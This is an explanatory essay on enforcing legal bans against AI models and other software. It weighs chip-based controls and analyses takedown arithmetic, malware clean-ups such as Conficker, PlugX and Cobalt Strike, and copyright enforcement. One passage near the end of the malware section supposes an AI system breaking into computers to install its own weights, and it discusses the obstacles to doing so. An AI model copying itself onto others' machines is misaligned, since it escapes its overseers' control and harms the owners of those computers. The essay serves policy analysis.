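# Enforcing Legal Rules Against Software and AI Models: Control Through Code or Through Computing Power

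## What a rule against software has to control

Legal rules against software forbid people to publish, hold or run a particular program or AI model. Legislatures and courts have aimed such rules at malicious programs, tools that break copy protection and encryption software, and lawmakers are now debating similar rules for AI models that developers post online for anyone to download. These targets have little in common except that each is a file or a set of files. Anyone who has a file can copy it at almost no cost, send it abroad in minutes and keep it on a drive that no official will inspect.

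Some writers on AI policy conclude that the law should act on hardware rather than software. The most capable AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive and which only a few companies know how to make. Whether these writers are right varies from case to case, depending on what the enforcer is trying to achieve and how much harm a few undetected copies of the software can do.

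### Programs, weights and chips

Programmers write source code, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the human-readable instructions that determine how an application operates. Other software translates the source code into a file of operations that a processor can carry out. When a user starts the program, the computer loads a working copy into memory. A rule can target the source code, the file or the running copy, with different results. Switching the computer off stops the running program but leaves the file on the disk. If the file is deleted, anyone who has the source code can build it again.

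Source code matters less for an AI model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers adjusted repeatedly during training. Developers store the weights in files, which a fairly generic program loads to run the model. The same program can run many different models, so a rule against one model has to control that model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which is large for ordinary software but fits on a portable drive.

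Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and its hosts, and users send requests over a network and get answers back. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. (Open source is a stricter label. Bengio and colleagues apply it to models whose developers also release such things as the source code, training data and documentation, on terms that allow any use, and they note that people still disagree about which components a release must include.) A regulator who wants a closed model withdrawn can write to the developer and a few hosting companies, but an open-weight model may have thousands of holders, most of whom never identified themselves to anyone.

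Compute is the computing power that trains and runs models, together with the chips that supply it. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Training a model takes vastly more compute than generating one answer with it. The developer pays for training once, and anyone who later copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training.

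### The argument for acting on chips

The argument has six steps:

1. A ban on a program or model is complete only when nobody can use a copy.
2. Copying is nearly free, every copy works as well as the original, and copies cross borders without passing a checkpoint.
3. Enforcers therefore cannot find every copy, and the ban stays incomplete.
4. Training and running the most capable AI models takes a very large amount of compute.
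5. Compute comes from chips, which are scarce and costly and which nobody can duplicate the way they duplicate a file.
6. So rules meant to control AI should act on chips.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, writes in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) that software "proliferates easily, has near-zero marginal production cost, crosses borders trivially", and can be modified immediately by its users. He says none of this is true of hardware. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium and proposes a legal cap, starting at 10^27 FLOP, on all the compute behind any model's output. Because the chip supply chain is narrow, he thinks checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies.

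*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same reasoning across current policy proposals, which treat compute as detectable, excludable (a supplier can deny it to a given buyer) and quantifiable in ways that model capabilities and training data are not. But the paper argues that the main policy instruments assume the technical means of control exist without demonstrating it.

The first half of the argument is older than modern AI. MIT Technology Review's *Taming the Web* traced the belief that nobody could control the internet to three convictions. People thought the internet was too international, so somebody would always host forbidden material somewhere; too interconnected, so one holder could supply millions; and too full of hackers, who would defeat any control and share the workaround. The article argued that the first two were wrong and that the third was probably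 right but probably irrelevant. Its judgment about hackers anticipates much of the dispute over AI models.

Controlling AI through hardware also has weaknesses. Powerful AI needs a great deal of compute with present methods, but that may change. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre concedes that as chips get faster, a fixed cap would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even single processors. He also concedes that better algorithms might force the cap lower, and that compute could eventually become largely irrelevant to what a system can do.

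Between its third and sixth steps, the argument also shifts from copies of software that already exist to a way of stopping software that does not exist yet. A cap on training does not affect weights that somebody posted last year, because the developer has already trained them. A rule about chips could still affect those weights, since people need chips to run them, but running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. The shift does not weaken Aguirre's case, because his purpose is to keep AGI from being built at all, but the argument is much less useful to an official who wants an existing model off the internet.

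### Five aims of enforcement

People who disagree about whether software bans "work" often have different aims in mind. At least five are worth keeping apart.

| Aim | What the enforcer tries to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing release | Keep the program or weights with their maker | One publication, leak or theft |
| Eradication | Remove every copy, including private and offline ones | One surviving copy |
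| Suppression | Make copies lastingly harder to find or use | Ordinary users still get copies with little effort |
| Deterring use | Make holders unwilling to run what they have | Many holders, or the most dangerous ones, run it anyway |
| Slowing new development | Delay the making of new programs or models of the same kind | Developers get there about as soon as they would have |

Preventing release is the only one of these that an enforcer must achieve before copies spread. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre warns that a capability is exceedingly hard to roll back once it proliferates. He adds that, even before release, an expensive system creates pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. On that view, a government serious about preventing release may have to prevent development as well.

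Suppression usually relies on intermediaries, the businesses between a file's maker and its user, such as hosting sites, cloud providers, search engines and payment firms. When an intermediary removes a file or service after a notice or an order, the removal is called a takedown. A rule can deter use without a takedown. For example, a company may have a model's weights on its own servers but not run the model because its lawyers forbid it.

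A measure can achieve one aim and fail at another. Suppose a court orders the largest hosting site to delete a model and the site obeys. If casual users give up looking, the order has suppressed the model. But it has done nothing to eradicate it, and may have made eradication harder, because holders who move from public sites to private channels leave fewer traces.

### The arithmetic of removal

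Eradicating a banned model is much harder than suppressing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people hold private copies and searchers find each copy with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. Few police operations could hope for that rate. On average, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 copies survive. The chance that searchers find all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

If there are N copies and searchers find each one with probability p, then N(1 − p) copies survive on average, and the chance of finding them all is p^N. For an even chance of finding all 1,000, the searchers would need p to be about 0.9993. For a 95% chance, they would need about 0.99995, which means missing only one copy in 20,000.

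The chance of eradication depends heavily on the assumption that each copy is found independently. Suppose all 1,000 copies sit on a single server, which the searchers find with probability 0.99. Each copy still has a 99% chance of being found and the average number of survivors is still 10, but the chance of eradication rises to 99%. Now suppose that 990 copies are within easy reach of the police and 10 are in a country that refuses to cooperate. The searchers still find 99% of the copies, but the chance of eradication is zero. Real cases are probably closer to the second example, because searchers tend to miss copies for a shared reason, such as encryption, offline storage or owners who live out of reach. The case of a developer that has lent its weights to a few known partners is closer to the first.

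The calculation also assumes that the number of copies stays fixed during the search. If the ten survivors double weekly, there will be more than 1,000 again in the seventh week. The calculation assumes that someone knows there were 1,000 copies to begin with. Without that number, an enforcer who stops finding copies can't tell whether none are left or ten are still hidden. Finally, it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a copy. Changing a single weight changes the file's digital fingerprint, even though the model behaves almost exactly as before.

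Public copies need a different calculation, because enforcers can see them and private holders can replace them. Suppose private holders upload s new public copies a day. Let k be the net daily removal rate, which is the share of public copies that intermediaries remove minus the rate at which the remaining copies multiply as other sites mirror them. The number of public copies, P, then changes by s − kP a day. It settles at P = s/k, where net removals equal uploads. With 5 uploads a day and a net removal rate of 0.5 a day, the number settles at 10.

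At the same rates, 1,000 public copies fall to about 11 within two weeks, and an official could truthfully report a drop of almost 99%. After that the number barely changes, however long the removals continue. Doubling the removal rate still leaves 5 copies. The stock reaches zero only if the re-uploads stop, and ten private holders who each post a copy every second day are enough to supply all five re-uploads a day. Removing 99% of the private copies could therefore leave the public stock unchanged, if the persistent uploaders kept theirs.

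The model breaks down if copies are mirrored faster than they are removed, because k is then negative and the stock grows without limit. A constant k also assumes that removals increase in proportion to the number of copies, which a small team may not manage. A team that can process four notices a day never catches up with five re-uploads a day. Publicity about a takedown might raise s, and automatic matching at the big hosting sites might raise k. The number of copies is also a crude measure of availability, since one copy near the top of a search engine's results may reach more people than a hundred that are hard to find.

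The re-uploads can also stop for reasons unrelated to searching. If the private holders lose interest or come to fear prosecution, s falls to zero and the public stock then falls to zero too, but every private copy remains. In that case, suppression succeeds completely without any eradication.

### Whether law needs to be perfect

Lawyers had a version of this argument in the 1990s. In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) replied to writers he called regulation skeptics, who held that a borderless network would defeat national law. He tests their view on an invented Seattle company that sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* as a digital file to a buyer in Singapore, where he supposes the book is illegal pornography. The skeptics say Singapore cannot enforce its law against the seller, and Goldsmith mostly agrees. A state enforces its law mainly against people who are in its territory or own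 assets there. Against anyone else, it needs a foreign court willing to honour its judgment, or an extradition, and extradition treaties generally require the act to be a crime in both countries.

Singapore can, however, reach the buyer and the buyer's internet provider, and it can regulate the hardware and software on which the file arrives. These measures make forbidden material harder to get. Goldsmith thinks a rule should be judged by whether it makes the activity difficult enough to keep it at a level that the regulator considers acceptable, since "regulation need not be perfect to be effective".

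He also recounts how, in December 1995, the Bavarian Justice Ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an online service, for carrying discussion groups with material that broke German anti-pornography law. CompuServe had an office, staff and servers in Germany, so it blocked the groups. Because its technology could not separate German customers from others, the groups disappeared for its users worldwide. The skeptics rightly took this as a warning that one country's law could affect people in every other country. It is also evidence that a threat against one intermediary could cut off a great many users at once.

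Lessig (2006), in *Code 2.0*, makes a similar reply to people who said that users would always find a way round online controls. He grants that they would, but argues that locks are useful even though people can pick them, and that a wire fence holds cattle that could push it over if they tried. He expects governments to work through intermediaries, which are fewer than users, mostly commercial and usually easy to pressure. His evidence is the American restriction of encryption software. Technically minded people still got the programs from many sites online, but Netscape and IBM were not going to build products that broke the law, and the rules substantially held back the development of commercial software that used encryption.

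Lessig is better known for the idea that software constrains people much as law does than for his further claim that governments and businesses can effectively regulate software itself. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) separates the two claims. A ban depends on the second, which Lessig limits: "Regulable code is closed code." A telephone company that changes its network on government orders changes it for every customer, and the customers can do little but accept it. Lessig contrasts this with a French request in 1996 that Netscape weaken its system for secure web transactions so that the French could read them. He argues that even a willing Netscape could not have given them that access, because the browser was open source and anyone could have written a replacement for the weakened part. The same limit applies to open-weight models. A government can order a developer to add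 restrictions to the next version, but users who dislike them can keep running the version they have.

Post (2002) wrote a rejoinder to Goldsmith, whose position he labelled "Unexceptionalism". Goldsmith later defended his side in a book with Tim Wu, *Who Controls the Internet?*, which Kerr (2007) called a "countermanifesto" against the 1990s vision of an internet beyond territorial law. Goldsmith's original claim was narrower than its later reputation suggests. He argued that national regulation was feasible and legitimate as a matter of jurisdiction, but acknowledged that how much control it would achieve depended on unsettled empirical and technological questions.

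How far the reply applies to AI models depends on the rule's aim. It doesn't help with eradication, which fails if even one copy survives. It applies best to suppression, because suppressing a program means almost the same thing as raising the costs of using it, which is Goldsmith's test. A government that wanted to keep a program out of ordinary use may be entirely satisfied if only ten public copies remain on obscure sites.

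Whether deterring use is enough depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. Most people and nearly all businesses will avoid a model that could get them taken to court. A copyright owner's losses are roughly proportional to the number of people who copy, so a rule that stops 95% of them prevents most of the loss. But if the rule is meant to stop one determined group from using a model to do something terrible, stopping 95% of users helps much less, because that group is likely to be in the other 5%. Lessig's analogy of a fence for cows depends on the cows having little desire to leave. He was writing about schemes for identifying internet users, for which a government mainly needed the majority to cooperate.

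Preventing release is a mixed case. The developers who can train a leading model are few, known and commercial, the kind of target that Lessig and Goldsmith both think the law can influence. But a release can't be undone. Suppose ten developers hold models of similar capability, and a rule has a 90% chance of keeping each one from publishing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Once one publishes, the public has the capability, and the restraint of the other nine has at most delayed this.

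A rule meant to slow new development is useful even if it only partly succeeds, because any delay serves its aim. The encryption rules, as Lessig describes them, are a partial success of this kind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) applies the same reasoning to hardware, arguing that governance can be effective without universal coverage as long as it catches new chips: if every new AI chip ships with attestation, a means of proving to others what the chip is and what software it runs, the ungoverned share of the world's compute will shrink as the new chips spread. The paper acknowledges that a significant fraction of compute will lie outside any such scheme in the meantime, but argues that the scheme only has to make evasion meaningfully costlier than it is now.

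That reasoning relies on a difference between chips and files. Chips wear out and become outdated, so whoever controls the new supply controls a larger share of the total every year. Files last as long as someone keeps them. A set of model weights from 2024 will run just as well in 2034, and although better models may have made it uninteresting by then, a rule about new copies doesn't reduce the number of existing ones.

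## Removing malicious programs from computers

Malware is software that damages computers, spies on their users or lets strangers control them. Using it to attack a computer is a crime almost everywhere, but police forces and antivirus companies have fought malware for decades without getting rid of it. Some people conclude that banning an AI model, which is also a set of files, wouldn't get rid of the model either.

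The comparison with malware poses the biggest problem for people who want a ban that never fails. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause in AI development would not be enough and that the world needs a permanent ban on general superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all people combined. His reason is that controlling such a system would take software that never has "a single slip up", but a permanent ban would have to hold for just as long. However, Yampolskiy wants to stop people from building superintelligence, while malware removal deals with copies that already exist. New malware also keeps appearing partly because a single programmer can write it, which isn't true of the most capable AI models. Malware is therefore better evidence of what a government could do after an AI model is released than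 of whether it could stop people from building one.

### What the law forbids

*All Your IP Are Belong to Us* (Rodriguez, 2016) found "no clear legal prohibition on creating malware" in the United States, so calling malware illegal is only roughly accurate. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into computers, damage them or extort money by threatening to do so, but it does not mention writing the software. Rodriguez compares malware to guns, where the law punishes the robber for the robbery but does not punish the gun's manufacturer.

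Prosecutors can still charge a program's author with conspiracy. Aleksandr Panin, the main developer of a criminal toolkit called SpyEye, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire and bank fraud. Andrew Auernheimer was also charged with conspiracy after he published a script that demonstrated a flaw in how AT&T handled iPad users' email addresses. He received a 41-month sentence, but an appeals court later threw out his conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Rodriguez treats Auernheimer as a security researcher and objects that the statute doesn't distinguish people like him from people like Panin. One research team dropped a project on a children's device after someone threatened the team with legal action under the same statute.

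In the 2000s, Britain and Germany made it an offence to make or supply hacking tools, but only for a criminal purpose, because security testers use many of the same tools.

The survival of malware is mostly evidence about laws that punish its use, because governments have hardly tried to eradicate it. Antivirus companies and universities keep live samples, which they need to build defences. Even if officials cleaned every infected computer, thousands of copies would remain in laboratories, and few people would mind.

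### Taking down a botnet

A botnet is a network of infected machines under one controller, who may use it to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic until it fails. The controller usually sends instructions through a few command-and-control servers. Police can seize those servers or ask hosting companies to disconnect them. They can also take over the internet addresses that the infected machines contact, so that the machines connect to a sinkhole, which is a server run by defenders. This cuts off the criminals and gives the defenders a log of which machines are still infected.

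Neither method removes the program from anyone's computer. To remove it, somebody has to clean the machines one at a time or, if the malware accepts commands, send it a command to delete itself. Botnet takedowns therefore have two stages, with very different results.

### Conficker after six years

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. A fix for the main flaw it exploited already existed, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. An industry coalition, the Conficker Working Group, took over or blocked the addresses that infected machines contacted, which mostly cut the criminals off from those machines. Two lapses in March 2009 let the criminals back into part of the network, which they used to sell fake antivirus software to almost a million people. By 2010 the group was calling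 the clean-up of infected machines its top failure.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measures that clean-up in 62 countries, using the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker suits this purpose because the criminals lost control of it early and gave up, so the number of infected computers after that depended mainly on how fast people cleaned them.

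Machines were hard to count because the logs record internet addresses. A German provider typically gave a customer a new address every day, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months, so counting addresses over a week would have made Germany look far worse than it was. Asghari and his co-authors instead counted the distinct addresses seen in an average hour and divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers.

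The number of infections in each country grew, levelled off around the end of 2010 and then shrank by a fairly constant proportion. Asghari and colleagues describe the decline with the formula

bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the number of infections at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median country had a γ of 0.009. Over 52 weeks that gives 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or a fall of about 37% a year. The slowest countries managed about 23% and the fastest more than 50%. At the median rate, infections halve roughly every 18 months, and a million of them would take about 30 years to dwindle to one. Nearly a million machines still had Conficker when the study ended.

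To speed this up, Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections declined faster in these countries than in those without a centre. The p-value for the difference was 0.54, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. With so few centres to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one. The German centre also opened in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place.

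Staff at the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed the Conficker data on to providers. The providers may have decided that a botnet nobody controlled wasn't worth the cost of phoning customers. Two North American providers that did contact their customers reported that some ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

Piracy and general technological development explained far more, together accounting for 78% of the variation between countries in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy rates had peaks 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates, perhaps because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. In many countries Conficker also declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so some of the 37% may be old computers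 that were discarded.

The Working Group stopped most of the harm within months, although almost none of the infected machines had been cleaned by then. The effort to eradicate the worm failed, even though hardly any owners can have wanted to keep it. The remaining infections still posed a risk. About 15% of the addresses in the log of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker log, though the overlap was only 6% when the researchers compared the logs day by day.

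### Deleting malware by remote command

American and French authorities removed PlugX, a spying program, without relying on computer owners to notice it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes the operation and attributes this version of PlugX to hackers paid by the Chinese government. French police and Sekoia.io, a security company, had found a way to make the program delete itself on command. The FBI tested that the command would not disturb anything else on a computer, and in August 2024 obtained the first of nine warrants to use it. By the time the last warrant expired in January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The owners typically hadn't known their computers were infected, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers.

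The American total is small compared with the spread of the program, which had turned up in more than 170 countries, according to Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware*. Deleting the malware does not fix the security flaw that let it in, so the U.S. Department of Justice urged people to install security updates to prevent reinfection. A year earlier, American officials had used a similar court-authorised method to neutralise a network of hundreds of small routers controlled by Russian military intelligence, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*.

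Police have also sent removal commands to much larger botnets, with less lasting results. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in under a year when police from several countries seized its servers in January 2021. In April they used the servers to distribute an update that removed the program, but a new version was spreading by November. In August 2023 the FBI redirected traffic from Qakbot, which it had found on about 700,000 computers, and sent those machines an uninstaller, but new Qakbot emails appeared in December. Both programs returned because somebody still had the code and wanted to use it.

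The *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) from Recorded Future, a company that tracks the servers criminals use, lists that pattern among the year's persistent trends, with police action "having often only temporary impact". The company's *2025 Year in Review* similarly reports that Lumma, a password-stealing program that criminals rent, proved resilient after police disrupted it, and that rivals such as Vidar partly took its place.

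### A botnet that nobody runs

Mozi is a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices. Infected devices pass the program and its instructions directly to one another, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023, either its makers or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that replaced Mozi with a program that did nothing, and observers widely described the botnet as finished.

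*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025. An earlier team counted about 17,000 a day in 2022. The update may have reduced the total somewhat, but differences in the two teams' methods could also explain the gap. Nobody seems to control the program any more. The researchers found five versions in circulation and saw no new ones during the study, and the most common instructions still tell devices to report to an address that appears to be offline.

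The median Mozi infection lasted only about ten hours, yet the total number of infections barely changed for months because new ones replaced the old ones as fast as they disappeared. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses on one Pakistani provider's network rose from 4 to 1,014. Because Mozi itself hadn't changed, Mohammed and colleagues suspect that people had connected old, insecure devices.

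Even so, Mozi has weak points. The researchers identified 83 devices that stayed infected throughout the study and that 71% of the others had listed as contacts. They think removing the best-connected devices could badly damage the network.

### When the source code gets out

Cleaning infected machines doesn't remove the malware's source code, which other people can still improve. ZeuS, a kit for building botnets, cost about $4,000 in 2010. As Rodriguez recounts, its author sold it under a licence that forbade customers to share the code with antivirus companies, and he locked each copy to the buyer's computer. SpyEye's author later took over the ZeuS code and threatened to hijack the machines of anyone who used pirated copies.

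In 2011 the source code leaked onto underground forums. Soon afterwards a seller offered Ice IX, an improved version that was also harder to remove, for $1,800, and SpyEye's customers began to switch. The developers lost control of their work even though they had a strong incentive to stop people copying it and no scruples about how they did so.

Mirai, the better-known case, had 200,000 to 300,000 devices at its peak, according to Mohammed and colleagues, and attacked targets with as much as 1.1 terabits of traffic a second. One of the botnet's creators posted its source code online in 2016. All three creators pleaded guilty in an American court the following year. The convictions may have discouraged other malware authors, but they couldn't remove the code from circulation, and other people were already running their own versions. Researchers have since watched rival variants compete for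 a limited supply of vulnerable devices, and one team followed the variants' evolution over six years.

### Unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is more like an AI model than Conficker or PlugX, because its users install it deliberately, while those programs infected computers without their owners' consent. Security testers use Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, to imitate an intruder on a client's network, and criminals use pirated copies to carry out real intrusions. Since 2023 its owner, Fortra, has worked with Microsoft and a healthcare security group to remove those copies from the internet. Microsoft called this a change from its earlier work, which had targeted the control servers of one malware family at a time.

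In March 2025, Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra has a commercial interest in this result, and it published neither the starting number nor its counting method. It gave more specific figures for a single police operation in July 2024, in which investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries and the providers took down 593 of them, or 86%. Fortra also says that the average time from detection to takedown is now under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

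Outside trackers still see a great deal of Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future (2025) found that it accounted for two-thirds of the control servers for tools of this kind in 2024. The company's next survey put it at about half of detections in 2025. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul – Dec 2025* ranks Cobalt Strike as the most common family on the botnet control servers Spamhaus observed, with 20% of the total for the top 20. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* reports a sharp, brief rise in December 2025 on networks newly assigned to a little-known organisation.

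None of this disproves the 80% figure. The trackers' percentages are shares of a changing total, so a tool could lose most of its pirated copies and remain the most popular of its kind. Recorded Future also warns that it keeps adding new detections, which makes years hard to compare. But the trackers' figures do suggest that criminals who want Cobalt Strike can still get it. They also have alternatives, and the use of competing tools such as RedGuard and Supershell grew significantly in 2025.

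Copies "observed in the wild" are presumably those running on servers, where scanners can detect them. A pirated copy on a criminal's laptop wouldn't count. So even if the 80% figure is exactly right, it measures how far use of the program was suppressed, and just as many people as before could still have it.

### How far the comparison fits AI models

Malware is in one respect easier to remove than an AI model, because people who download a model usually want it. The PlugX warrants worked because nobody resisted them, and an owner who wanted to keep the program could have copied it to a spare drive. People who want to keep a model would hear about a ban before anyone came to enforce it, and they would move the files across when they bought a new computer. Copies of a model may therefore disappear more slowly among keen users than Conficker did, at 37% a year, but they could disappear faster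 among people who tried the model once and later need the disk space.

Enforcers would also struggle to measure their progress. Asghari and his co-authors could track Conficker for almost six years because infected machines kept contacting the sinkhole, and devices infected with Mozi can be detected because they search for new victims. A downloaded model can run without contacting anyone. It also has no built-in command to delete itself and no control server whose loss would disable it. A closed model is more like an ordinary botnet in this one way, since its developer can cut off every user by shutting down the service.

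Enforcing rules against an AI model is easier in one respect than removing Mozi. Mozi has kept running without its operators because each infected device searches for others to infect, whereas a file of model weights stays where it is until somebody copies it.

That would change if an AI system could break into computers and install its own weights there, which some people find the most worrying version of the virus comparison. The size of the weights would be an obstacle. Malware is often only a few megabytes and goes unnoticed on a home router, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second. The model would then need costly hardware to run at a useful speed, and the owners of such hardware are more likely than the owner of a router to notice a stranger using it. Smaller models could be hidden on more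 computers, but they would also be less capable.

Software updates also make old malware less effective, but they don't stop an old AI model from writing a convincing fraudulent email. The newest flaw that Mozi exploits dates from 2022, so the botnet depends on devices that nobody has updated.

The Cobalt Strike campaign is probably the best guide to what a government could achieve against an open-weight model. If someone offered a banned model to the public from rented servers, investigators could find the service and send the hosting company a notice, and most companies would probably comply within days or weeks. If someone ran the model on a computer at home, there would be no hosting company to notify.

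## Copyright enforcement against copied files and banned tools

Many people want free films and music, and they look for another copy when enforcers remove one. A banned AI model that the public liked would be more like a pirated film than like Conficker, because hardly anyone wants malware. The evidence about copyright enforcement is also better, because courts and police have closed or blocked particular websites on known dates, and economists have compared what people watched and bought before and after.

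### Whom copyright owners can act against

Copyright owners can sue the people who share files, as American record companies did in the early 2000s. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reviews the research on such measures. The American legal threats made people less inclined to share, but most of the music stayed available. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take file-sharers to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but then enforcement weakened and sales returned to normal. A French law that penalised people after repeated warnings raised digital music sales by about 25%, but a study of similar laws in six countries found no increase in box office sales. Suing the public is also expensive and unpopular, so copyright owners have mostly turned to the services that supply the files.

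Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers, but the company ran the index of who had which song. A court ordered it to refuse certain searches, such as "Metallica", and later to keep out all copyrighted music. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England et al., 2002) reports that users left as the index shrank. Some of Napster's successors had no central index, so record companies and film studios sued the firms that distributed the programs. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a firm that distributes a program to promote infringement is liable for its users' infringement, even if the program also has lawful uses. The ruling relied on evidence that Grokster had tried to attract infringers, so it didn't outlaw file-sharing software in general. Grokster shut down that year.

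Copyright owners use takedown notices to remove files one at a time. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), an American hosting company is not liable for infringing files that its users post, as long as it removes them promptly after a valid notice from the copyright owner. GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, says it does little more than check that a notice meets the legal minimum. A user who objects can send a counter-notice, and GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Owners can therefore easily remove a copy if they know its address. Danaher and colleagues cite research by Reimers, which found that when a firm got pirated e-books removed from websites and search results, sales of the affected titles rose by 15%.

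If a site's owners are abroad and beyond a court's reach, the court can order local internet providers to block the site. Providers often do this by refusing to look up the site's name for their customers. More than 25 countries have tried such blocking. It doesn't remove the files, and people can still reach them through a copy of the site at a new address, a rival site, or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Some courts have responded with dynamic orders, which extend to new addresses as the site moves. ITIF (2021), a think tank that favours blocking, describes a 2020 order of this kind from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that required two large Dutch providers to block The Pirate Bay, one of the best-known pirate sites.

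Police can also seize a site's servers and web address. This takes any files on the servers offline until somebody uploads them again, but files that the site only linked to stay online.

### The darknet prediction

Biddle and his three co-authors worked at Microsoft, though they were giving their own opinions. They used "darknet" for all the networks and technologies with which people share digital content, including friends who swap discs. (The word now more often refers to websites that people can reach only with anonymity software.) They predicted that enforcement might hold the darknet back for a while but would not get rid of it. The argument rests on three assumptions:

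1. Some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

If the assumptions hold, one person who defeats copy protection can pass an unprotected copy to everyone else. Biddle and colleagues then listed what a darknet needs: a way to put files in, a network to carry them, devices to play them, storage, and a way to search them. Most of these are ordinary technologies that were getting cheaper every year. Search was the easy target for lawyers, because they can consult a public index as easily as anyone else.

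So they expected that if courts closed the public indexes, people would go back to sharing with friends. A student might copy a film from someone in her dormitory and give it to her family, while a few enthusiasts with many contacts passed popular files between groups. As long as people didn't share with strangers, it was hard to imagine how anyone would observe or prosecute them.

The files did stay in circulation, but a great many people kept using public sites. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, report that Megaupload, where users stored files and shared links to them, held 25 petabytes of data and accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. Biddle and colleagues had warned that a large central server makes an easy legal target, but users apparently preferred the convenience, and their choice gave enforcers such a target.

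The 2002 paper also left more room for enforcement than its main prediction suggests. Even weak copy protection works well when groups of friends have no contact with one another, but strong protection is useless if every file reaches everyone at once. Real networks fall between these extremes, so copyright owners benefit from slowing the spread of files.

Biddle and colleagues wrote about works that thousands or millions of anonymous customers can obtain. They excluded military and industrial secrets, which would include the weights of a closed model. An open-weight model meets the first assumption on the day of its release, because it has no copy protection to defeat.

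### Closing a large site

American authorities shut Megaupload down in January 2012. To find out whether its users then started paying for films, Danaher and Smith relied on the fact that the site was much more popular in some countries than in others. In December 2011, 16.9% of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site, against 1.8% of Americans. If the shutdown led people to pay, sales should have risen more in Spain. Using weekly figures from three film studios for digital sales and rentals in 12 countries, they estimated versions of

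ln(sales) = country effect + week effect + country trend + β · M · A

where M is the share of a country's internet users who had visited Megaupload, and A is 1 after the shutdown and 0 before it. With each country's own trend taken into account, β came out between about 2.5 and 3.3. At 2.5, Spanish sales were e^(2.5 × 0.169) ≈ 1.53 times what they would otherwise have been, while American sales were only e^(2.5 × 0.018) ≈ 1.05 times as high.

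Across the 12 countries, digital revenue was 6.5–8.5% higher over the following 18 weeks than it would have been without the shutdown. The same test a year later showed no such rise, so the season can't explain the increase. The overall figure depends heavily on the United States, which had almost two-thirds of the sales before the shutdown. Much of the correlation in sales came from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico, and the calculation assumes that Americans who lost Megaupload reacted as people in those countries did. Danaher and Smith also couldn't tell whether the new customers returned to piracy after 18 weeks.

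Some of the gain may have come from other sites' fear of enforcement. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) point out in *Catch Me if You Can* that, within days, two of Megaupload's competitors stopped letting users download files other people had uploaded. Their own study, of the German streaming site kino.to, is much less encouraging for copyright owners.

German police seized kino.to in June 2011, when it had 79% of the German market for unlicensed video streaming. Aguiar and colleagues compared the web browsing of 5,000 people in Germany with that of 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain, where practically nobody used the site. Relative to people in those countries, Germans reduced their visits to pirate sites by only 4.5%. Even former kino.to users cut their visits by only about 27%, because many moved to other pirate sites. The researchers found little sign that Germans switched to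 legal sites.

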